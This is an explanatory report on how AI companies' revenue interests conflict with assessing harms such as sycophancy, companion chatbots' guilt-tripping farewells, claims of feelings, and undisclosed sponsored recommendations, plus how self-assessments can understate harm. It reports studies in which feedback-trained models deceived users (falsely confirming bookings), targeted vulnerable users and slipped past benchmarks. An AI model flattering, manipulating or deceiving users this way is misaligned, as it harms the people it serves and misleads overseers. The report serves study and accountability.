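# Conflicts of interest when AI developers assess harms that also drive revenue

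## What the conflict is and how AI companies earn money from use

The company that sells an AI chatbot usually also studies the harm the chatbot does, chooses the remedy and informs the public. This creates a conflict of interest when the harmful behaviour also brings users back. Suppose an update makes a chatbot agree with users more readily, as a ChatGPT update did in 2025 before OpenAI withdrew it. Most users like the change and return more often, but a few who are prone to delusions spend weeks talking to a chatbot that confirms their false beliefs. The company must then judge how serious the harm is, knowing that the remedy may drive users away.

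A *conflict of interest* exists when someone's stake in one matter could sway their judgment on another, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from that company's lawsuit even if she would have ruled fairly, because the parties have no way to check. An AI developer can likewise have a conflict without lying or acting in bad faith. Assessing a harm takes dozens of small decisions about what to count, where to set a threshold and when the evidence is good enough to act on, and honest people with money at stake may lean the same way on many of them.

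A *revenue-linked harm* comes from a product behaviour that also raises use or income, so reducing the harm costs the company money. One example is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Another is emotional dependence, especially on *companion chatbots*, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Other examples are sessions that run longer than is good for the user, sexual or romantic content that draws people in, use by minors whom a stricter age check would turn away, and advertising that steers a purchase. Many other harms don't create this conflict of interest. When a chatbot crashes, or gives a wrong answer that the user notices, the user may leave, so the company has its own reason to fix the fault.

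Whether flattery hurts the seller depends largely on whether users can recognize it. A seller will tone down flattery so heavy that people mock it, because it hurts the business, but has no such reason to tone down flattery that people take for good judgment.

### Where the money comes from

OpenAI, for example, earns money from consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, usage-based access for software developers, and advertising, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Together these were bringing in about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). That figure is a run rate, meaning revenue from a recent period extended over twelve months.

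A flat subscription brings in the same amount however much the customer uses the product. ChatGPT Go, the cheapest paid ChatGPT plan, costs $8 a month in the United States. The company earns more when customers renew, and they may renew because the product is useful or because it has become hard to give up.

With usage fees, a customer pays more when its software sends more text through the model. The customer is often another company, which may run its own companion app. In that case, the model's developer profits from long conversations on that company's app, and both firms have a conflict of interest.

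ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that adults on the free and Go plans see ads, while users on more expensive plans do not, and that free users can decline ads if they accept fewer daily messages. For the test, OpenAI said it would not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts are under 18, and would keep ads away from health, mental health and politics. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), a language model infers the user's intent from several turns of the conversation, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the ad system is separate from the one that writes the answers, and that the ad programme covered 89 countries in October.

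OpenAI's ad business is growing fast from a small base. It passed an annualized run rate of $1 billion at the end of August. The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, though EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that this pace may not last beyond the shopping peak. Even the higher figure is only about 6% of the company's total. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, assuming that its products would have 2.75 billion weekly users by then. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion in October, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

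Axios notes that critics of ad-funded services say the model pushes companies to keep people online as long as possible. The link between time spent and revenue is less direct for ChatGPT, because most of its ad campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. An extra hour of chat therefore earns nothing by itself, and a conversation about loneliness should carry no ad. But habitual use is still indirectly worth money to the company, because someone who talks to ChatGPT every day will also ask it about things they might buy, such as holidays or headphones, and where settings allow, the ad system can draw on that person's earlier chats.

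A more direct conflict would arise if sponsorship influenced a chatbot's answers. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models in situations where the company's incentive conflicted with the user's interest, and found that most models favoured the company in many of them. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much in 83% of cases. GPT 5.1 disrupted a purchase by bringing up sponsored options in 94%, and Qwen 3 Next concealed prices in unfavourable comparisons in 24%. These results do not describe the system OpenAI says it uses for ChatGPT, which keeps ads separate from answers. But they suggest that the company has to enforce that separation, since the models tested would not reliably have protected the user without it.

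Use can also be worth money before anyone pays for it, because investors value a young company on its growth. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) described OpenAI in August as under pressure to justify an $852 billion valuation ahead of a stock-market listing. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) reports that OpenAI's latest funding valued it at $1.25 trillion. Forlini reports that its revenue has been flat for two months, about 20% below internal expectations, and that it plans to list in 2027. Losing weekly users is bad news for a company in that position even if none of those users pays. Firms that carry no advertising face the same pressure. Anthropic, which promised in a Super Bowl commercial that its chatbot Claude would stay ad-free, sells access to business customers and has had public shareholders since November.

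### How use shapes the product

Product teams mostly judge changes by *engagement metrics*, which measure how much people use a product, such as how many open it each day, how many return within a week, and how long a session lasts. They seldom use revenue directly because it responds too slowly to show whether last week's change helped. To measure a change's effect on engagement, they run an *A/B test*, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares their behavior. For example, a company might give 1% of users a warmer chatbot for two weeks and see whether more of them come back. Such a test will detect a small rise in return visits, but it will probably miss a dependence that takes six months to form in a few users out of every thousand.

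Teams can protect against side effects with a *guardrail metric*, a figure (such as the complaint rate) that a change may not worsen beyond a set limit. This covers only the side effects the company has chosen to measure. If nobody has set a guardrail for flattery, a more flattering version can pass every check and reach all users.

Pursuing engagement can make a chatbot flatter its users, but so can training it on human feedback. In this training, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Raters tend to reward agreement, so the chatbot learns to agree. The philosopher Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, stresses that this happens whatever the developer's business model. A model's flattery is therefore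 not evidence that its developer was chasing revenue. Revenue matters when the developer decides how much flattery to remove.

### Four jobs in one company

The company that makes that decision usually also measures the harm, discloses the result and profits from the product. OpenAI's handling of its ad launch is a small example. In March 2026 it reported that ads had no impact on its "consumer trust metrics" and cited this as support for expanding the pilot. In August it said its measures of trust had stayed strong and again gave this as a reason for confidence. OpenAI chose the measures, collected the data, made the decision, wrote the announcements and receives the income. Its findings may be correct, but readers cannot check them because neither announcement defines the measures or gives their values.

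The arrangement is much the same for mental health, where the stakes are higher. Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies writing for Georgetown Law (2025), reviewed OpenAI's five-step plan for reducing harmful responses to distressed users. Under the plan, OpenAI would define the problem, measure it, validate the approach, mitigate the risk and keep measuring. Outside clinicians took part, but the former officials could not establish how independent the clinicians were, or whether the clinicians' advice could prevail when it conflicted with making money. They recommend separating revenue optimisation from decisions about model safety, and expect few firms to do so unprompted.

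### The aligned-incentives argument

Companies answer that they have good reason to look after their users because their business depends on trust. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts user trust ahead of revenue. It adds that building the ad platform on these principles from the start can align its incentives with what people want.

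Advertising currently brings in perhaps $3 billion of $50 billion in revenue, and much of the rest comes from people and firms who pay because they trust the answers. Letting advertisers pay to influence those answers would put the larger sum at risk for the sake of the smaller one. That tradeoff would be different if advertising revenue reached $100 billion.

Sceptics point to Facebook as a precedent. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation which found that Facebook kept allowing harmful advertising after it knew of the damage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has himself argued that an ad-funded product can profit from serving people poorly. In November 2025 he said that ads on a Google search "are dependent on Google doing badly". PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after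 monthslong delay* quotes the remark alongside OpenAI's own promises.

A more basic problem is that trust depends on what users perceive. If a chatbot hid a price and the user found out, trust would fall and the company would suffer, so the argument holds in that case. But a user whose bad idea the chatbot has just praised is likely to trust it more. Lange observes that each reply can look helpful on its own while the drift over months goes unnoticed. The argument also assumes that the company can wait for trust to increase revenue, which is harder when it is missing its quarterly targets.

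Another defence is that every reply costs the company money, so a heavy user on a flat subscription is less profitable than a light one and may even cause a loss. OpenAI's offer of fewer free messages in exchange for no ads is consistent with this. On a flat plan, the company gains nothing from an extra hour of chat in itself, but it can gain from attachment if attached users stay subscribed for longer. Suppose, for illustration, that a subscriber pays $8 a month and each message costs the company one cent. If the subscriber sends 300 messages a month and leaves after four months, the company keeps $5 a month, or $20 in total. If the same person grows attached, sends 500 messages a month and stays for a year, the company keeps only $3 a month but $36 in total. Above 800 messages a month, the company loses money and would prefer less use. The defence therefore holds for the heaviest users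 on flat plans, but it fails where attachment delays cancellation. It also does not apply to usage fees, because the customer pays for every message.

### Do developers owe users loyalty?

If incentives cannot guarantee good conduct, the law might require it. A *fiduciary*, such as a trustee, must by law put another person's interests ahead of their own. Lange argues that a developer is also a fiduciary if people use its assistant over long periods.

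Lange argues that the developer has wide discretion over things that matter greatly to the user, including mental health, time and judgment. The user cannot inspect the training data or the evaluations, and comes to rely on the system more as it accumulates personal history. Lange accepts that this power alone does not make the developer a fiduciary, since employers have discretion over their employees' interests without being fiduciaries. A fiduciary must also undertake, expressly or by implication, to act in the other person's interest, and that person must reasonably rely on the undertaking. Lange finds this undertaking in the assistant's design, because an assistant that presents itself as attentive and concerned invites reliance, whatever the terms of service disclaim. Companion chatbots meet this test most clearly, but a general assistant that someone has used for months and entrusted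 with personal details also meets it.

Four duties follow, and loyalty bears most directly on revenue. A trustee who puts the trust's money into a venture she profits from breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the breach depends on the basis for her decision. Lange applies the same reasoning to a developer whose interest in engagement shapes how its chatbot treats people, whether or not anyone is harmed. The duty still permits profit, and metrics that track real benefit to the user raise no conflict. Satisfaction scores measure that benefit imperfectly, and they become a loyalty problem when the company knows they mislead but doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Metrics tied to retention or monetisation create a direct conflict.

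Fiduciary doctrine then calls for eliminating the conflict, neutralising it if it can't be eliminated, or stopping the activity if neither is possible. Neutralising it would mean separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the chatbot's behaviour, having outsiders review training and evaluation, recording the reasons for decisions, and making identifiable people responsible for them. Lange doubts that this will be enough with current methods. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but Lange contends that developers of commercial assistants optimise the engagement metric itself.

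Companies dispute that last premise, which is a factual one. OpenAI's denial covers time spent but does not mention return rates or growth in users. There are also legal objections. In 2019, the scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen argued against an earlier proposal to treat digital platforms in general as fiduciaries. They said that the conflict is built into the business, that enforcement would fail at scale, and that the label might crowd out stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the duty to long-term use of assistants and offering it as a complement to regulation, aimed more at how companies organise themselves than at individual lawsuits. The narrower scope helps with the problem of scale but does less about the built-in conflict, because companion chatbots, where the duty is clearest, also depend on users' attachment for business.

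The duty of candour requires disclosure, but a warning at sign-up that the chatbot tends to flatter would not be enough, because users forget it or assume the current conversation is an exception. The duty of good faith limits how a developer may fix the problem. If it makes its chatbot more argumentative for users' own good, even at a cost to itself, it may still wrong people who never agreed to the change. The duty of care includes a duty to look for harm, so on Lange's account, a developer that could detect a slowly accumulating harm but does not look is already in breach. If it says monitoring would be too expensive, reviewers with no commercial ties to it should be able to examine its cost models and publish their findings.

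## Finding the behaviours that raise both use and harm

Searching for revenue-linked harms works best one behaviour at a time. "Addictive design" is too broad to test because it includes much of what people like about a product as well as what hurts them. A chatbot pleading with users who say goodbye is a narrow enough behaviour that a tester can count how often it happens and an engineer can switch it off. Candidate behaviours can come from user complaints, product changes that won A/B tests, and what competing products do.

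For each candidate, a reviewer can work through five steps:

1. Define the behaviour and the alternative to it. Comparing flattery with scolding is a different test from comparing it with balanced advice, and may give a different answer.
2. Ask whether the behaviour raises use or income. The best evidence is an A/B test that counts what users do over months. What they do in one sitting is weaker evidence, and what they say they would do is weaker still.
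3. Ask whether it harms people, using some measure other than satisfaction, since users may like the thing that harms them.
4. Find out who bears the harm. A behaviour that most users enjoy can badly hurt a few, and an average will hide them.
5. Grade the evidence on use and the evidence on harm separately.

The grades for use and harm often differ. A company collects data on use every day by running the product, but evidence of harm usually requires a study that someone must decide to fund. The combination of a clear yes on use and an unknown on harm deserves the most suspicion, because the company has little commercial reason to find out whether the behaviour raises harm.

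### How training on approval produces flattery

Training on human feedback can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose raters see two replies of equal quality, one of which agrees with the user, and they pick the agreeable one 55% of the time. A reward model, trained to predict their choices, gives the agreeable reply a higher score. In the standard formula, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The developer then trains the chatbot to raise its score, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the chatbot's original odds of agreeing by e^(gap/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 7.4, and a chatbot that agreed half the time now agrees 88% of the time. These figures are only illustrative,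 because real training weighs many qualities at once and stops short of the ideal solution.

Developers can also train on users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. A chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but users reveal a good deal about themselves as they talk, so training on users' ratings can teach it to treat different people differently.

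Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users and rate its replies. They trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, had it hold new ones, and repeated the cycle. Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour appeared or grew in all four of their settings. A therapy-style chatbot encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. A booking assistant told users that their ticket was booked when its booking tool had failed. A third chatbot left out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and a fourth agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

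The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify them from cues in their background and behaved well with everyone else. If the other 98% approve of honest advice, giving it to everyone gets 98 approvals per 100 users, while tailoring the replies gets 100. Training therefore rewards tailoring even when the minority is tiny, provided the chatbot can tell who belongs to it.

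The obvious fixes did not work reliably. When Williams and colleagues made standard safety examples up to three quarters of the training data, the therapy chatbot scored better on safety tests but stayed nearly as harmful. When they filtered out conversations that another model judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of travelling. The manipulative models' scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change, so a company could run those tests in good faith and see nothing wrong.

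This early result came from small models, although the researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Its main weakness is that the users were simulated, so the experiment did not test whether real people prefer validation. Later work has tested this directly.

### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models affirm what a user has done. They used 11,587 prompts, including general requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and statements describing harmful acts. Another model labelled each reply, and the researchers calculated what share of the replies that took an explicit position were affirming.

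The researchers report that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did across the datasets. The figures behind that 49% are differences in percentage points, not ratios. On the general advice questions, human advisers affirmed the asker 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the range as 38 to 55 points above the human rate. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The human rate for those posts is 0% because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict.

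The 87% excludes the many replies that took no explicit position, so it does not describe all the advice that models give. The models tested are also no longer new. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports tests run from March to August 2025 on models including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then examined the effects. In the most realistic, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their conduct as justified, and half to one instructed to treat it as unjustified. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers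 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

The effects on judgment were larger when participants read a short reply about an imagined dispute, with increases of 62% and 43% in how right they felt. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. The effect held across ages, personalities and levels of experience with AI, though people who already thought well of AI were more easily convinced that they were right.

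The finding on users' willingness to return matters most for the conflict of interest, but it is less secure than the finding on judgment. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The result may therefore reflect a dislike of disapproval as much as a liking for flattery. A chatbot that tactfully pointed out the other side's view might keep nearly as many users, in which case fixing sycophancy would cost a company little. The experiment also recorded only what people said they would do, not whether they came back.

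### Appeals not to leave

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people who use companion apps say goodbye to the chatbots. Across three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one. A company can therefore detect when an engaged user is about to leave.

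The researchers then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two people classified the replies. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some tempted the user to stay with a secret or a selfie, and some described physically holding the user back. Such tactics appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish.

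The widely quoted average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the figure to 31%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a public purpose, and it sold no premium features at the time. Its lower rate fits the idea that incentives shape the replies, but one app is weak evidence, and Chai had the lowest rate of the other five even though it carries advertising. An outside audit also can't establish whether a company designed these replies or the model learned them from the way people write fiction and romance, though in either case the company profits from them and could remove them.

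To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants randomly received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. Those who got the polite farewell stayed 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. Those who got "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics kept people for an average of 42 to 63 seconds. The paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" is roughly accurate, but the comparison group had hardly stayed, and the largest gain in time was 82 seconds.

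Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained part of the extra typing after all five messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In 250 conversations that continued past the goodbye, about three quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings. An engagement metric based on the number of messages would count replies from annoyed, curious and polite users as successes.

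In a further experiment, 1,137 people rated how they would feel about a company whose chatbot sent such messages. On a 100-point scale, their intention to quit the app averaged 46 after a neutral farewell and 74 after the message in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm. After the "one more thing" message it averaged 43, about the same as after the neutral farewell. That message was the most effective at keeping users in the conversation, and it was among those that damaged the company's goodwill least. Market pressure might remove the crude appeals and leave that one.

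The harm De Freitas and colleagues demonstrate is that people who had decided to leave stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. They did not measure damage to anyone's health or relationships. Losing a minute this way once is trivial, but they did not test whether it matters when it happens every night to someone who already struggles to log off.

### Claims to be human or to have feelings

In one of the five farewells, the companion claimed to have feelings: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" This kept people 26 seconds longer than the polite farewell, the smallest gain of the five, and raised intention to quit to 70. Participants in a paid study may be a poor guide here, since it is easy to mock a plea from a companion they met fifteen minutes ago. Someone already attached to their companion could react very differently. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I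 exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika users have a romantic relationship with their companion.

The best evidence on chatbots that claim to be human comes from one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which 801 people read identical AI-written replies. The researchers told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Those who thought a person had written the reply trusted it more and were more willing to come back for advice, so a chatbot that passes for human could attract more repeat use. But the label made no significant difference to how far flattery swayed their judgment. A rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI might therefore reduce misplaced trust without reducing the harm from flattery. A warm, chatty tone also had no significant effect on judgment, which suggests that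 making a chatbot sound colder would not solve the problem either.

### Memory and personalisation

Memory is the hardest of the five behaviours to assess because it is plainly useful. A chatbot that remembers a user's illness or job gives better advice, but that stored history also makes rival products less attractive. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, list adaptation to the user's preferences among the common features of companion apps. It is reasonable to guess that memory raises retention, but that guess does not distinguish users who stay for the better advice from those who stay because leaving has become painful.

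The evidence that memory contributes to harm is indirect. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues could single out susceptible users because it had personal information about them, and the researchers warn that a memory function could let harmful behaviour develop for one person's profile while everyone else sees a normal product. The experiments on flattery and goodbyes did not vary memory. In the companion-app audit, the researchers opened new accounts or started fresh conversations to keep earlier chats from affecting the replies. The manipulative farewells they recorded therefore did not depend on shared history, and an audit of that kind would miss any tactic that does.

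### Sponsored recommendations

When a chatbot favours a sponsor's product, the company's income rises directly, but people may well use the chatbot less. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of chatbot pricing, assumes that advertising reduces the value consumers get from the service, and notes that a sponsored comparison may favour a product that suits the user less well. The company's short-term income therefore conflicts with the user's interests and, to some extent, with the company's own future business.

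In experiments by Wu and colleagues, 23 models acted as travel agents. Their instructions encouraged them to favour certain airlines but did not order them to. A user then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a sponsored ticket or a similar one at about half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer. Eighteen models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 28% of trials, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and GPT-5.1 in 50%.

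Customers whose messages suggested a well-paid job got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for those who seemed poor. Models that brought up the sponsored airline after a user had already chosen another failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so every model would have passed a check limited to factual accuracy. Instructions to serve only the customer helped with many models, but GPT-5.1 often still recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time.

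*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on ten openly available models and two of OpenAI's older ones. The open models favoured the sponsored flight 47% of the time, and OpenAI's did so 53% of the time. These rates depend heavily on who does the scoring. For the same set of replies, the sponsored share was 47% with one AI judge and 71% with another. An early version of the paper's software gave 4.7% because the judging model reached its length limit before it could answer. A company that reports a single low figure should therefore publish its scoring method with it.

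They also found that one added sentence from the user cut the effect to 1% on the open models and zero on OpenAI's. The sentence asked for a neutral comparison table and then for the cheapest acceptable flight. The second request tells the model which answer to give, so the table may account for less of the reduction. Few users who trust a recommendation will think to add such a request.

The results for users in financial distress were much more troubling. When instructed to promote payday lenders, the open models did so in 958 of 1,000 trials and OpenAI's in all 200. A desperate borrower is in no position to compare lenders, and Maier and colleagues conclude that only the model's own safety training could protect such a person.

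Neither team tested ChatGPT's actual ad system or had real customers, so the number of people who would have bought the more expensive ticket is unknown but unlikely to be negligible. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 121 randomised trials in which AI models were as good as humans at shifting people's attitudes and behaviour.

### Lasting harm, and use that helps

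There is little evidence that any of these five behaviours causes lasting harm across a population. The experiments with people described here lasted minutes, and even the randomised trial by OpenAI and MIT ran for only four weeks. Short studies that find no lasting harm are also weak evidence that none occurs. Reports of serious harm to individuals are a good reason to investigate, but they cannot establish how often a design feature causes such harm or how many of the same people would have been harmed without it.

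Heavy use may also help some people. Someone who is housebound or recently bereaved may talk to a companion every evening because it makes the evening bearable. Some of the best evidence for this comes from De Freitas, who also criticises the farewell tactics. In an earlier study, he and his colleagues had 314 people talk to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. They report that such conversations can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In *Tool or Companion*, Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) also find some evidence of short-term relief and better mood, alongside reports of emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm.

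A week of relief doesn't establish whether the companion will help someone through a bad period or replace their efforts to see other people. But the finding does rule out treating daily use as a harm in itself, and a regulator who simply capped hours of use could take something valuable from people with few alternatives.

But it does not excuse the particular behaviours. If people benefit from feeling heard, a companion can provide that and still let them leave when they say goodbye, as Flourish did in all 200 of its trials. A company that defends a manipulative feature by citing its benefit to lonely users should have to show that the benefit depends on that feature. The table applies the procedure to all five behaviours, using the evidence above.

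| Behaviour | Does it raise use or income? | Does it harm users? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Probably. Stated likelihood of return was 13% higher than with a disapproving chatbot. | Yes, in the short term. People felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends. | Use: fair, since it rests on intentions and lacks a neutral comparison. Harm: good for a single conversation, thin beyond that. |
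| Appeals not to leave | Yes, within a session, by up to 82 seconds per goodbye. Crude appeals may cost users later. | They hold back people who want to go. Effects on wellbeing are unknown. | Use: good for one session. Harm: weak. |
| Claims to be human or to have feelings | Probably. A plea of need added 26 seconds, and belief in a human author raised intended return. | Plausibly, through misplaced trust and guilt. | Use: fair. Harm: weak, with no test on users who were already attached. |
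| Memory and personalisation | Plausibly, through better answers and a higher cost of leaving. | Possibly. A trained model singled out susceptible simulated users. | Weak on both counts, because the evidence is indirect. |
| Sponsored recommendations | Income: yes, if users buy. Use: it may fall. | Yes, if users follow the advice and overpay or take a predatory loan. | Model behaviour: good, and repeated by a second team. Effect on real buyers: untested in these experiments. |

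## Measuring the harm when the seller does the measuring

AI companies could strengthen the evidence of harm because they hold the conversation logs and can run experiments on millions of people. Such research would be a *self-assessment*, a study of the harm a company's own product does. Depending on its design, a self-assessment can make the harm look small even if every sentence in it is accurate.

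### How the choices move the number

The designers first have to choose an outcome. They can score the chatbot's replies, look for signs of distress in what users write, or find out how users' lives are going. Replies are the easiest to score and improve. But scoring them can miss harm, because a chatbot can give a flawless reply to someone who is about to lose their job because they stay up talking to it every night.

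A company can make a harm look much rarer through its choice of users, threshold and denominator. Imagine a companion app with a million weekly users who send 100 million messages a week. Two thousand users, or one in 500, show signs of serious dependence. Minors account for 100,000 of the users, 400 of the dependent users and 10 million of the messages. If the company studies only adults, the rate falls to 1,600 in 900,000, or about one in 560. If it then counts only people who write that they can't cope without the chatbot, perhaps 600 remain, or one in 1,500. If each of them sends ten such messages a week and the company counts messages instead of people, it can truthfully report that one message in 15,000 shows signs of dependence, which looks thirty times rarer than one in 500. There are legitimate reasons for each choice. For example, research on minors raises problems of consent, and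 a high threshold avoids false alarms.

A short study can also miss harms that develop slowly, and a weekly figure doesn't show whether the same people are affected each week. If one user in 500 is affected each week and they are different people every time, about one in ten is affected over a year. If they are always the same people, the yearly figure stays at one in 500, but those people are affected all year.

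The decision about when to stop a study can also distort its results. A tester who checks the results five times and stops at the first significant one raises the rate of false alarms from 5% to about 14%. A company that ends a study as soon as the benefit is clear may truthfully report no significant harm because too few cases had built up to show one.

Some bad measurement choices have nothing to do with money. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that in-house testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who look for the failures they can imagine. A prompt that a security researcher recognises as manipulation may seem like friendly conversation to a child. Williams and Scurrell conclude that developers are structurally incapable of ensuring safety by evaluating themselves. That goes too far as a claim about what self-assessment can find, since OpenAI's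 own research has produced unwelcome results about its heaviest users.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known self-assessment of this kind is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of each of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, first using the roughly 800 million weekly users assumed in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, then using the 1.2 billion ChatGPT had in October 2026. The second conversion is only an illustration, because it assumes the shares have not changed.

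| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People at 800 million | People at 1.2 billion | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The user shares are three to seven times the message shares, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both. For suicide, however, the user share counts only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message share also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. The share of users would presumably be higher than 0.15% under the broader definition.

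To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to each type of sensitive conversation and to good and bad replies. It then used a detection system to flag matching conversations. Any detection system misses some real cases and flags some false ones, and when a condition is rare, the false ones can make up much of what is flagged. Suppose 0.05% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.03% of all users. It will report 0.07%. It will report the same figure if the true share is 0.10%, it catches 60% of them, and it wrongly flags 0.01% of all users. OpenAI explains this tradeoff in a footnote but gives no error rates, so a reader can't tell whether the published figure is too high or too low.

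The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some users in crisis. To find out whether the chatbot made them better or worse, someone would have to compare them with similar people who used it differently or not at all.

OpenAI gave three kinds of evidence for its headline claim that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies by 65% to 80%.

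| Area | Fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test: acceptable replies before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

All three columns show improvement, so the replies probably did improve. The size of the improvement is much less certain. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. For real use, OpenAI gives the relative fall but not the starting rate, so a 65% fall could mean that undesirable replies went from 20% of these conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI also used its taxonomies both to train the model and to track its performance,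 so a flaw in a taxonomy could harm users without lowering the score.

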